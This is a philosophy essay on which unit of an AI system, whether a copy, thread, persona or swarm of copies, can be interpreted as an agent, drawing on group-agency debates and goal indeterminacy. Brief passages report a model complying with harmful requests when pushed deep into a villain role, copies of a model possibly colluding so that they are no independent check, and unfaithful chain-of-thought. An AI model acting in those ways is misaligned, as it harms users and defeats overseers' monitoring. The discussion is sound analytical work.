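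A company may also switch from one model to another in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a thread, a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin think that a new model brings a new mind. As a model writes, it stores the results of its internal calculations and uses them to choose later words. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Before starting the line, it had formed an internal representation of "rabbit", the word it would end on. A different model that took over halfway through would receive the text but not these stored results, and might end the line with "habit".

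For an interpretivist, this is a difference between predictions. We should expect "rabbit" even after the switch if we ascribe the plan to the thread, but not if we ascribe it to the copy. But if a visitor has told the chatbot that her grandmother wrote the letters, the new model can read this in the transcript, so ascribing the belief to the thread will work well. The thread may therefore be a good unit for beliefs about what people have said but a poor one for unspoken plans.

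The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts long enough to be the person we seem to be talking to. A language model produces text in small steps, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that results stored from earlier steps connect them much more richly. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st step draws on 64,000 separate channels of information from the hundred before it. An interpretivist can answer Birch without this count. For her, there is enough continuity if ascribing one set of beliefs and goals predicts the replies throughout the conversation.

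### Is it only playing a part?

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that a language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes a piece of text and gives the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so Shanahan thinks it misleading to speak of its beliefs. Once the model is part of a chatbot, the whole system exhibits behaviour, and speaking of its beliefs is a little closer to the ordinary use of the word. This is a reason to interpret the running copy rather than the weights, and perhaps to prefer an agent with tools and memory to either.

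Shanahan and others have also described chatbots as playing roles. On this account, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise, the model can produce many characters, such as a knowledgeable physician or a Shakespearean villain, and selects one that suits the context. If Clio says that she loves old handwriting, we can expect her to keep saying so, much as we can use Macbeth's ambitions to predict the next line of an actor playing him. But to predict what the actor will do if the fire alarm rings, we need to know what the actor wants.

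One way to decide whether to interpret the character or whatever is playing it is to find a situation in which they would act differently. Beckmann and Butlin report such a case. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but the model complies when researchers push it much further into the part. When something is at stake, the assistant's goals still predict what the model does in the light version, while Voldemort's goals predict it in the deep version.

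Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a character of the deep kind, which is stable, recognisable across conversations, and supported by identifiable patterns inside the model. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had gradually led a model to talk like Aura and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored results from its earlier replies, moving them towards the usual assistant, without changing the transcript. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists through a conversation partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

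Personas add two candidates to the list. The unit might be a persona within one conversation, in which case a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. Or it might be a persona across every conversation where it appears, in which case everyone who has met Aura in a given model has met the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these and the running copy. They point out that an interpretivist has reason to attend to personas, because an observer who still expects a helpful assistant after the conversation has drifted will be wrong.

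But she could correct that mistake without replacing the unit. After an iron rod went through his skull, the railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and rude, and people generally say that one man's character changed. Aura also keeps access to everything the assistant learned earlier in the conversation. It seems simpler to say that one copy has changed its goals, unless we want to predict what the same persona will do in another user's conversation. Birch would say there is no mind here, only something the user imagines. Keeling and Street (2026) reject that view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

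### Many trunks, one root

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah, all growing from one root system. Each trunk looks like an individual, since cutting one down leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on earth. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that individuality in AI systems is often closer to this than to the human kind. A mountaineer's body, mind and motives all reach the top of Everest together, so we don't ask which of them got there. In an AI system, the weights, the conversation or the character can change while the other two stay the same.

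Kulveit describes two opposite mistakes that come from treating an AI system like a human individual. One is to expect too much stability. An observer sees a chatbot make a choice in an artificial dilemma and assumes it will choose the same way elsewhere, although its behaviour depends heavily on context. The other is to miss cooperation between systems that look separate. Someone who interprets each copy on its own may not expect a hundred copies to act together without exchanging messages. But a copy may do something partly because it expects others like it to do the same. For example, if each copy at the archive expects the others to guess the date of an illegible letter instead of reporting it as illegible, all of them may guess.

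This matters if the archive wants some copies to check the others. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fight. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is very hard because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other. Two copies of a model are less closely connected than two hands, and Kulveit offers the comparison as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about how often copies collude. Still, it shows why we can't assume that two copies are two independent players.

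### One hundred copies

The archive could use its hundred copies in several ways, and the best unit of interpretation depends on which it chooses.

Suppose it uses them as an ensemble. All hundred copies read the same letter separately, and a program adopts the majority's answer. The letter comes from either 1872 or 1892, and the observer knows from testing one copy that it picks 1872 in 60% of runs. If each copy independently has that 60% chance, more than half of the hundred will pick 1872 about 97% of the time. The ensemble is therefore much more predictable than any one copy, but the observer can work this out from the voting rule and what she knows about one copy, so she learns nothing new by ascribing a belief to the ensemble.

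The copies also differ from a hundred separate experts because they share whatever misled them, so counting more of them makes the answer more consistent without making it more likely to be true. If the letter actually dates from 1892, voting has turned an error that one copy makes 60% of the time into one the ensemble makes 97% of the time.

An ensemble may even be less coherent than its members. If the program takes separate votes on whether the letter dates from 1872, whether Anna Weiss wrote it, and whether both are true, it can record a contradiction that no copy believes, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The observer can also predict this from the tendencies of a single copy.

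Next, suppose that each copy takes a hundred letters and dates them without help, which is a very simple division of labour. If a single copy dates 80% of a fair sample correctly, the observer can expect about eight thousand correct dates from the hundred copies. Treating them as one agent would give her the same number.

An observer has more reason to treat copies of a model as one agent when they share notes and correct one another. Copy 12 reads that Anna Weiss broke her wrist in March 1874, notices that her writing slopes to the left afterwards, and records this in the shared notes. Copy 80 then has to date a letter in left-sloping writing. On its own, it would date the letter to 1872, but after reading the note, it chooses 1874 or later. Other copies go back to Anna's earlier letters and correct their dates. An observer who had tested only isolated copies would not predict these changes.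 She would predict better by ascribing to the swarm a belief about Anna's wrist and the goal of a consistent chronology. She would then expect any new fact about Anna to lead to more corrections, whichever copy discovers it.

Anyone who knew what was in the notes copy 80 reads could predict its next answer. But a model of copy 80 alone can't predict what it will read next week, because those notes depend on what the other copies find and which of their claims pass checking.

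The observer also needs to compare the swarm with a single copy that works through all ten thousand letters, keeps the same kind of notes and takes a hundred times as long. If the single copy produces much the same dates and makes the same corrections, the swarm has added only speed. The useful unit is then an agent with memory, and it hardly matters whether one copy or a hundred write in the notebook. But the results might well differ. A copy that has not seen how another reached a date may catch a mistake that the other would miss when rereading its own work. But if copy 12 is wrong about the wrist and nobody checks, the error will spread to all the copies that read the note. In both cases the outcome depends on how the copies interact, which the observer can't learn by watching only one of them.

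The copies can also become less alike as they work. They keep the same weights, but if one has spent a week on postmarks and another on handwriting, their notes and conversations will lead them to answer the same question differently. The observer can then rely less on tests of a fresh copy to predict what either will do.

### Does agency depend on where we draw the line?

We could draw a copy's boundary to include its notes or to leave them out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like this affect every judgement about agency. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

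To illustrate the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we can often include or exclude a software component, and quantities such as the best available strategy may change with the boundary.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its movement, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. To identify the source, we need a model of causes and effects, and the answer depends on which variables we include. If we leave the archivists out of our model of the archive, the swarm will look like the source of decisions that the archivists dictated.

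The condition about goals raises the lectern's problem again. Abel and colleagues argue that separating meaningful goals from empty ones requires a further principle, such as how useful it is to ascribe the goal.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes of behaviour we count as adaptation. The same difficulty arose over whether a language model with fixed weights has a fixed policy. Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and think a formal proof should be possible.

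The step about boundaries is less troubling than it sounds. If one observer asks about a copy and another asks about a copy with its notes, they may be asking about different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, and their other steps do show that an observer has to settle more than the boundary. But a judgement that depends on a frame can still be objective once we have chosen one. For example, a passenger's speed is objectively zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

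Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that we could use Dennett's stance to choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This works only if we know what we want to predict. Two archivists can therefore agree on all the facts and still choose different units. One who wants to predict how a copy will answer her next question should probably interpret the copy, while one who wants to predict the finished chronology should consider the swarm.

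Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things organise themselves, would reject this approach. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* explains, they hold that an agent draws its own boundary rather than getting it from an observer. A cell does this by maintaining its membrane, whereas the archivists decide which copies belong to the archive's swarm. A swarm that recruited its own copies and expelled unreliable ones would come closer to meeting the enactivists' standard. Interpretivists would also find this useful evidence, since they could predict the swarm's membership from its goals.

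### Can all of these units be agents at once?

The interpretivist principle applies to each unit separately. If ascribing beliefs and goals to copy 80 reliably predicts its behaviour, it is an agent, and if the same is true of the swarm, the swarm is an agent too. The principle does not require us to choose between them. We already accept that a judge has her own aims while the court she sits on has a policy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* mentions the more radical suggestion that each human mind consists of smaller agents, in which case no level would be privileged. Units can also overlap without one containing the other. For example, copy 80 might belong to both the swarm and a team that answers the archive's email.

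Counting agents this generously has no obvious limit. A hundred copies form about 10³⁰ subsets, and nearly any sixty copies will behave in some ways as if they wanted to date letters. It seems absurd to say that the archive has more agents than there are grains of sand on earth.

We could avoid this by counting only the unit whose interpretation gives the best predictions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's approach, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, points in this direction. They look for units whose behaviour follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Counting only the best unit would exclude the sixty copies, because the full swarm is easier to describe and interpreting it lets us predict more.

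But it would also have strange results. Copy 80 would stop being an agent when the archive added it to a well-organised swarm, even if the copy still dealt with each letter exactly as before. The best unit also varies with the question, so agents would appear and disappear as the archivists asked different questions. An interpretivist who thinks that having beliefs is an objective matter can't easily accept that.

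A less drastic rule would admit an extra unit only if ascribing goals to it improves our predictions beyond what the units already admitted allow. Any particular sixty copies will fail this test, because we can already predict what they do as a group from what we know about the swarm and its members. The swarm passes if the copies correct one another, and the voting ensemble probably fails. But the improvement depends on what the observer already knows, and someone with a complete model of all hundred copies might predict just as well without ascribing goals to the swarm. The rule is therefore better as advice to an observer with limited information than as a theory of which agents exist.

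It also gives her a way to deal with the archivists. Suppose the swarm dates a famous letter to 1892, which would make it a forgery, and the archivists always overrule dates that would embarrass the city. She should interpret the swarm to predict what it will write in its notes, but to predict the published catalogue she should interpret the swarm and the archivists together, since that larger unit will print 1872. Each ascription predicts something that the other gets wrong, so she has reason to keep both. If the archivists dictated every date, the swarm would be like the car with a driver, and she would have no reason to ascribe a view about the letter to it.

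A court has to be stricter about the unit. If a collector relies on the catalogue and buys the forged letter, the court must answer what *How to Count AIs* calls the "Which AI Did It?" question, and he should recover his money only once, not separately from the copy, the swarm and the archive. The choice of unit can also change the legal category. The typology classes an organisation such as the archive as a collective, non-human agent whose power to act in law is conventional. A single AI system would be an individual, non-human agent, for which the same power is controversial. A court would therefore have good reason to make the archive pay, but that ruling wouldn't settle whether the swarm had a view about the letter.

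## May the interpreter look inside the group?

To find out whether the archive's swarm has a view about the famous letter, an observer could read the notes and messages that its copies exchange, but it isn't obvious that interpretivism allows this. For a person, interpretivism puts the boundary roughly at the skull. The observer can use anything she does or says, or would do or say, but her neurons do not settle what she believes. Dennett contrasted his position with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that a pattern of belief must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain.

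A group has no skull to separate its internal processes from its outward behaviour. When five committee members argue before the committee acts, their argument might be part of the committee's behaviour or more like the activity of neurons in a person's brain.

### Where does a group's behaviour begin?

An interpreter can't ignore everything that members do, because then the group would have no behaviour left. If a department's library team keeps the books in order, for example, it does so only because its members move books. One proposal is to look at whom or what the members are dealing with:

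> Something a member does is outer behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group.

A member who puts a book back on the shelf is acting on something outside the team, but two members who discuss where the book belongs are dealing only with each other, so their discussion is part of the team's inner mechanism. This fits Tollefsen's claim that we can predict what Ford will do about gas prices while ignoring what its managers do among themselves.

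Interpretivism needs some limit on what the interpreter may look at inside the group to differ from functionalism, which requires internal states with the right causal roles. In a group, those states will often be states of the members and their discussions. If the interpretivist bases her ascriptions on the same discussions, the two theories will rest on the same facts and differ little.

The line between a group's inner workings and its outer behaviour is hard to draw precisely. A meeting warms the room, but "engaging" with something outside the group has to mean more than leaving physical traces on it, since neurons leave traces in a brain scanner and nobody calls that behaviour. Writing is a harder case. If a committee consists only of its members, its minute book is outside it, so the secretary who records a decision is engaging with something external. Any deliberation would then become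 outer behaviour as soon as somebody wrote it down. We could avoid this by counting the minute book as part of the committee, but then the committee would no longer consist only of people.

Some relevant facts also lie outside the membership. In an example from the philosopher Brian Epstein (2015), the board of the Boston area's transport authority can set subway fares only after a parliamentarian, who is not on the board, has gavelled it into session. If he hasn't, the board has decided nothing, even if its members all agree to raise fares and sincerely think they have done so. An observer who listened only to the members would wrongly conclude that the board had raised fares.

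### Two committees with the same members

Functionalists can use the distinction between outer behaviour and inner mechanism to construct a counterexample to interpretivism. A philosophy department fills each committee by drawing five names from an urn, then puts the names back for the next draw. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five people. Suppose each committee consists only of those five people.

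Whatever these five people do towards outsiders is now outer behaviour of both committees. If they email their colleagues about teaching methods, both committees have sent the email, at least if we describe the behaviour before ascribing any intentions. Yet it seems that only the teaching committee intended to send it. The interpretivist can easily explain this in this case, because the email is probably signed and its topic also suggests which committee is acting, as the topic did when the Dress Code committee proposed a rule against spandex.

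But suppose the teaching committee decides to play a prank, and its members hide alarm clocks that will go off during lectures. Nothing on the clocks shows which committee is responsible. An observer sees five people buying and hiding clocks, and this behaviour belongs equally to both committees.

The interpretivist can reply that a group's beliefs and goals depend on what it would do as well as what it does. If the head of department threatened to dismiss the culprits, the members would admit that the teaching committee had planned the prank. The idealised interpreter knows this, so she can ascribe the intention to the right committee.

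The final version of the example rules out such an admission. A university rule lets each committee dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members decide to toss a coin to settle what each committee intends.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching committee intends to dissolve | itself | the public engagement committee |
| Public engagement committee intends to dissolve | itself | the teaching committee |
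| What outsiders can observe | both committees end | both committees end |

The coin lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist, so nobody can question them afterwards. Before the toss, neither committee was disposed to reveal what it would intend, because the coin had not yet settled that. So no outer behaviour, actual or possible, distinguishes heads from tails. Yet the five members know how the coin landed and will all say that each committee dissolved itself.

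Functionalists can look at the meeting to explain what the members know. They might say that an intention belongs to the teaching committee only if it has the right causal link to whatever represents that committee to itself. They would have to defend this condition for individuals too, but they can at least point to a real difference between the two outcomes.

### How can an interpretivist answer?

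She could deny that there are two committees. Most philosophers who write about groups think that two groups can have the same members, since the groups may have different duties and powers. But Richardson (2022), in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, argues that a group is nothing over and above its members. In one case he discusses, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court also make up a special committee on judicial ethics. When they hear an ordinary case, it seems true that the Court is in session and false that the committee is. Katherine Hawley's explanation is that one group plays two roles, as Boris Johnson did in 2015 when he was both mayor of London and a member of parliament. Other philosophers think it is literally true that the committee is in session, but misleading to say so. Richardson rejects these linguistic explanations and argues that there seem to be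 two groups because we take them to be subject to conflicting social norms.

This view may be right about what groups are, but it doesn't help the interpretivist much. Even if the same five people are a single group, we still want to know whether that group planned the prank in its role as the teaching committee. After the coin toss, we can ask what it intended in each role, and its outer behaviour is no more informative than before.

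She might instead deny that the committees had any intentions, but if they are not agents, it is unclear which groups are. The denial is also hard to believe because the committees meet the requirements that interpretivists introduced to exclude humanity and the lectern. They are consistent, they issue statements, and nothing about them is as strange as a body with an empty head.

A more tempting answer is to count the discussion at the joint meeting as part of the committees' behaviour. The functionalist objects that this gives up what made interpretivism distinctive, and that we wouldn't let an interpreter of individuals escape a similar problem by reclassifying brain activity as behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, because members' discussions consist of speech, which an interpreter can make sense of in the usual way, and brain activity does not. But this answer does abandon the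 claim that an observer can treat a group as she treats a person, without examining how it works inside.

The best answer seems to be that there is no fact about which committee intended to dissolve which. The functionalist replies that the members know which, because they were there. But the interpretivist can accept everything they witnessed, including how the coin landed and what they had agreed it would mean. She can also accept that, under the university's rules, each committee counts as having dissolved itself. She denies only that any of this makes a difference to what the committees intended, because no prediction about either committee depends on it.

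The same answer applies to a woman who silently decides to forgive her brother and dies in the same instant, having done nothing beforehand that would have shown which way she would decide. Most of us think she forgave him, but an interpretivist has to say there is no fact about whether she did. The committees are a more awkward case because five witnesses survive. However, the committee example needed an obscure rule, a coin and immediate dissolution to rule out every difference in behaviour. Ordinary intentions last long enough to affect something, as the teaching committee's plan for the alarm clocks did, so the interpretivist can accept this result.

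### Corver's interpretivism from the inside

After the prank, the head of department may be unable to make anyone confess, but might find the minutes of the teaching committee's meeting in a drawer. It would be perverse to ignore them. List and Pettit's view allows the head to read them, because it treats a system's make-up as indirect evidence of how it will perform. The minutes would then be evidence of what the committee would say under pressure, and perhaps of whether it will try another prank.

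Corver argues that we can interpret a collective agent accurately only by looking inside it, and he opposes the kind of interpretivism that treats it as a black box. He thinks our primary evidence about a group's beliefs, desires and intentions should be the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes.

Whether this turns interpretivism into functionalism depends on what the members' attitudes are evidence of. If they are evidence of how the group is disposed to behave, Corver's proposal is about method. The group's belief still consists in its dispositions, and interviewing the members is a good way to discover the ones it has not yet displayed. An interpretivist can accept this without changing her principle, but it gives her no new answer about the coin toss, where the members' knowledge isn't evidence of any disposition of the committees.

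If members' attitudes also help to make an ascription correct, two groups could have the same outward dispositions and different beliefs. That solves the puzzle about the coin but contradicts the interpretivist principle, at least if behaviour means outer behaviour. Taking members' attitudes into account need not amount to functionalism, though. A functionalist looks for a state inside the group that has the causal role of a belief. An interpreter who has looked inside the group could instead ask which beliefs and goals make the best sense of everything she has found, even if no single state inside the group corresponds to each one. The two approaches would usually give the same answer, and it is unclear how much the remaining difference matters.

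Corver's proposal works well as advice about evidence in the case of the carmaker's committee, since member B's reason for lying explains the committee's false judgement about gas prices. But an observer who knew only what the members believed would have been misled.

Other groups have attitudes that their members can't tell us about. Suppose a company hires a law firm to respond to any legal trouble, and the firm takes a position so technical that nobody at the company understands it or tries to. This still seems to be the company's position, and an observer would learn more about it from the court filings than from the employees. Or suppose a coffee chain adopts a policy of opening new shops wherever its planning software recommends. If the software picks Namibia, we can predict that the chain will expand there, even if none of its managers has thought about Namibia. In such cases we should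 look inside the group, but not mainly at what its members think.

### Reading an AI collective's messages

The operator of an AI collective can usually see far more of its internal workings than an observer of Ford can see of Ford's. Agents often coordinate by exchanging written messages and editing shared files, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Whether these records count as outer behaviour depends on whether the observer is interpreting the collective or an individual agent.

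| Record | For one worker agent | For the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a customer | Outer | Outer |
| Message to another worker in the team | Outer | Inner |
| Entry in a shared file | Outer, if the file is not part of the worker | Inner, if the file is part of the team |
| Reasoning written before acting | Inner | Inner |

An interpretivist can use the team's internal records if she treats them as evidence about what the team would do. If she refused to use anything internal, she would have to ignore most of what the operator can see.

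Suppose the same five worker agents serve two teams at an airline. The refunds team is supposed to pay quickly for damaged luggage, and the fraud team to catch false claims. Each team has its own instructions and task list. One of the agents writes to a customer from an address that both teams use and asks for a photograph of her suitcase. The request suits either team's goal, so it doesn't show which team wanted the photograph.

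The observer could wait for the next step to see which team asked for the picture. If it was the refunds team, a clear picture of a broken handle should lead to payment. If it was the fraud team, a worker will probably check whether the same picture has appeared in an earlier claim. Or she could look up which task list produced the request and predict the next step.

Unlike the two committees, these teams share only some of their parts, if we count their instructions and task lists as parts. It makes sense to count them, because a team with different instructions would behave differently even with the same workers. But an outsider still can't see which list a request came from, so the practical problem remains.

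With software, it is also much less far-fetched that a group could end suddenly. The airline might delete both teams a second after the email goes out. This case is still closer to the prank than to the coin toss, because until the deletion the fraud team was disposed to compare the photograph with earlier claims and the refunds team was not. An interpretivist can therefore say that the fraud team wanted the photograph, and cite the surviving log as evidence.

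The operator can also test whether a message matters. She can run a copy of the fraud team, delete the message in which one worker warns another about a suspicious claim, and see whether the second worker still investigates the claim. If so, the warning did not prompt the investigation, even though the log makes it look as if it did.

### How far can we trust written reasoning?

An interpreter can also read a worker's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, but it is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes experiments in which models changed their answers when researchers only reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. The models then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. When researchers put the correct answer in the question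 as a hint, models often invented a derivation that led to it and didn't mention the hint.

Models can also correct a mistake without writing the correction down. If a worker's written reasoning contains the wrong purchase date but the worker uses the right one, an observer who trusts the text will predict an error that never occurs. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning in writing long after they have fixed on an answer. In that case the later steps look like deliberation but don't affect the result.

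The same paper cites two studies from 2025 that found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that directly test whether models need their written reasoning. In one, researchers cut short the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. The paper concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so the airline may learn little about other workers or other kinds of claim by testing one worker on one kind of claim.

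This may be a reason to trust some messages between agents more than a single agent's reasoning. If one worker has read the customer's receipt and another has not, the second can learn the price of the suitcase only from what the first writes down, so the message has to include the price for the team to succeed. But a worker's explanation of why it thinks the claim is suspicious may contain nothing the team needs, and could be as unreliable as the reasons models gave for their multiple-choice answers.

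*Position* (2026), which proposes training language models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test that suits an interpretivist. Researchers change the factor that a model called decisive in its reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the worker writes that it asked for a photograph because the suitcase cost more than $500. The operator can submit the same claim for a $100 suitcase. If the worker still asks for a photograph, the price was probably not its reason.

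An unfaithful explanation shows that an interpreter who looks inside a group mostly finds more behaviour, which she has to interpret and test like the rest. A worker's message is internal to the team, but it is still something the worker did. Even the reasoning a worker writes for itself is text it produced, not a direct view of the calculations behind it. An unfaithful explanation doesn't show that the worker has no goal, since people also misdescribe their own reasons, and B's vote misrepresented what he believed.

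Inside evidence is most useful when the group has not yet acted on its plans. Suppose the fraud team's workers agree in their messages on Friday to reject every claim from one travel agency, starting on Monday. Nothing the team does over the weekend reveals the plan to an outsider, but the operator can predict the rejections from the messages. If they begin on Monday, she has some reason to rely on the team's messages next time, but if the agency's claims go through as usual, she should go by what the team did rather than what the messages said.

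## What if several goals fit the same behaviour?

Suppose that on Monday the fraud team rejects every claim from the travel agency, as its messages led the operator to expect. She knows what the team planned, but perhaps not why. The team may want to stop false claims, or it may want to save the airline money and have picked an agency whose customers rarely complain. Both goals fit everything the team has written and done so far.

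She may simply lack evidence. If one of the agency's customers proves beyond doubt that airline staff crushed her suitcase, a team that wants to stop false claims should pay her, while a team that wants to save money should look for another reason to refuse. But some rival ascriptions may fit all possible evidence equally well, which is called indeterminacy of interpretation.

When two rival goal ascriptions serve an idealised interpreter equally well, an interpretivist must accept that no further fact settles which is correct. Someone who thinks that goals are hidden states inside a system can still say that one of them is correct, even if nobody will ever know which.

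### Rabbits, boats and thermometers

The philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known case for indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. The linguist could point to the animal's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. To ask this, he must already have translated the local word for "same". If he translates it as "part of the same animal", the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine argued that translators could always make adjustments like this, so quite different translations would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

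Davidson found a similar trade-off between what people mean and what they believe. In his example, a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat differ in the position of one mast. Either the friend has misjudged the boat or he uses "yawl" to mean ketch. A question or two would probably settle it. If no question would settle it, Davidson thought the remaining choice was no more worrying than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

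Interpreting goals involves the same kind of trade-off. If the fraud team pays a false claim, it may want to stop fraud and believe the claim is genuine, or it may know the claim is false and want to keep a frequent flyer happy.

Dennett went further than Davidson, arguing in *Real Patterns* that two interpreters could ascribe substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions about her, without any deeper fact to settle who was right. He gave the example of two gamblers who bet on different patterns and both got rich.

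Suppose one observer assumes the fraud team wants to stop false claims, and is wrong whenever the team ignores a small fraud. Another assumes the team wants to save money, and is wrong whenever it pays a large genuine claim. Each correctly predicts nine decisions out of ten. According to Dennett, both might have found a real pattern. But a third observer could probably predict more decisions than either by assuming the team wants to stop frauds large enough to be worth the effort. Dennett's conclusion follows only if there is no better ascription like this, or if every better one is too complicated to use.

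### One policy, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Researchers describe the person's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and try to recover those numbers from the person's policy, meaning how they choose actions.

Suppose a courier firm sends a van when it rains and a bicycle when it is dry. If the firm is rational, the van must have the higher reward in the rain and the bicycle in dry weather, but we can't infer anything else about the rewards from these choices. In the rain, the firm would choose the van whether the rewards for van and bicycle were 10 and 9 or 10 and −100. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* calls it a classical insight that behaviour doesn't generally identify a reward function, citing Andrew Ng and colleagues (2000) and Joar Skalse and Alessandro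 Abate (2024). In the extreme case, a constant utility function fits any behaviour, so even a rock counts as a perfect agent.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, never changes what the agent chooses, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which day is warmer. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching a rational agent in more situations. For example, she could raise the price of fuel and see how high it gets before the firm stops using the van in the rain.

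The problem becomes much harder when the agent may also make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases and errors. They prove that any reward function can be paired with some planner to yield any given policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless.

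Three of their combinations, applied to the courier firm, look like this:

| Firm | Van in rain | Bicycle in rain | Van when dry | Bicycle when dry | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule, whatever the reward |

All three firms send the van in the rain and the bicycle when it is dry. Watching them in new situations doesn't help tell them apart, because a firm that wants the opposite of what the competent firm wants, and always chooses the action that serves its own goals worst, will match the competent firm in every situation. The problem remains even if the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

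They argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any combination of planner and reward has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The combinations in the table are barely more complex than the policy. Even the competent firm's goal is nearly empty, since the firm only wants to do what it already does. A sensible account, on which the firm wants dry parcels and low costs but tends to misjudge the weather, is likely to be more complex. It also has a reversed twin of about the same complexity. The argument doesn't prove this for every case, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a language could be designed to favour the sensible account.

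Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which she can't derive from behaviour alone. They add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Dennett's method already assumes that the system is rational, which rules out the perverse firm at once. For an interpretivist, rationality is part of what it means to have a goal, so she isn't guessing at a hidden reward function. But the assumption is much less helpful in close cases. If the firm sends a bicycle into a storm, it may have misread the forecast, or it may care less about dry parcels than she thought. The assumption doesn't determine whether she should revise the belief or the goal she ascribed to the firm.

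### Further choices in a group

The interpreter also has to decide whether a group believes something or merely accepts it. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and reason from that premise, without believing it. Some philosophers think groups accept things but never believe them. K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers argue that belief responds only to evidence, whereas groups adopt views that suit their goals. Raul Hakli points out that people can't believe something at will, while a group seems free to change its view whenever it likes. L. Jonathan Cohen held that belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and if he is right, a company presumably has no beliefs.

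An interpretivist would look at how much of a group's behaviour the accepted view guides. Suppose that, to please investors, the carmaker's board adopts a forecast that sales will double. If the company keeps ordering steel for last year's sales, it accepts the forecast only when it talks to investors. If it also borrows, builds and hires for doubled sales, and drops the forecast when orders fall short, she has good reason to call it a belief. Knowing whether the company also feels that the forecast is true wouldn't improve her predictions. She and Cohen would still disagree about what belief is, but more facts about the carmaker wouldn't settle that.

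A different problem arises when an observer works out a group's attitude from its members' attitudes, because the result can depend on the rule she uses. Suppose the nine members of a housing co-operative rank three materials for a new roof:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Slate | Metal | Tile |
| 3 | Tile | Metal | Slate |
| 2 | Metal | Tile | Slate |

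Slate has the most first choices. In a run-off between the two leaders, the two members who prefer metal switch to tile, and tile beats slate by five votes to four. If the members compare the materials in pairs, metal beats slate by five to four and tile by six to three. Three reasonable rules give three different results, so even an observer who knew every member's mind completely could not tell which roof the co-operative wants.

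List (2014) calls a view worked out in this way an aggregate attitude, which is always relative to a rule. He distinguishes it from a corporate attitude, which we ascribe to a group because the group behaves as a single agent. If the co-operative has always held run-offs, orders tiles, and finds another supplier when the first goes bankrupt, the observer can say that it wants a tiled roof. Before it has settled on a rule or done anything, there may be no fact about what it wants. The same is true of an ensemble. If nine models rank three repairs in these proportions, an engineer can change the ensemble's "preference" by editing one line of code, without any model changing its ranking.

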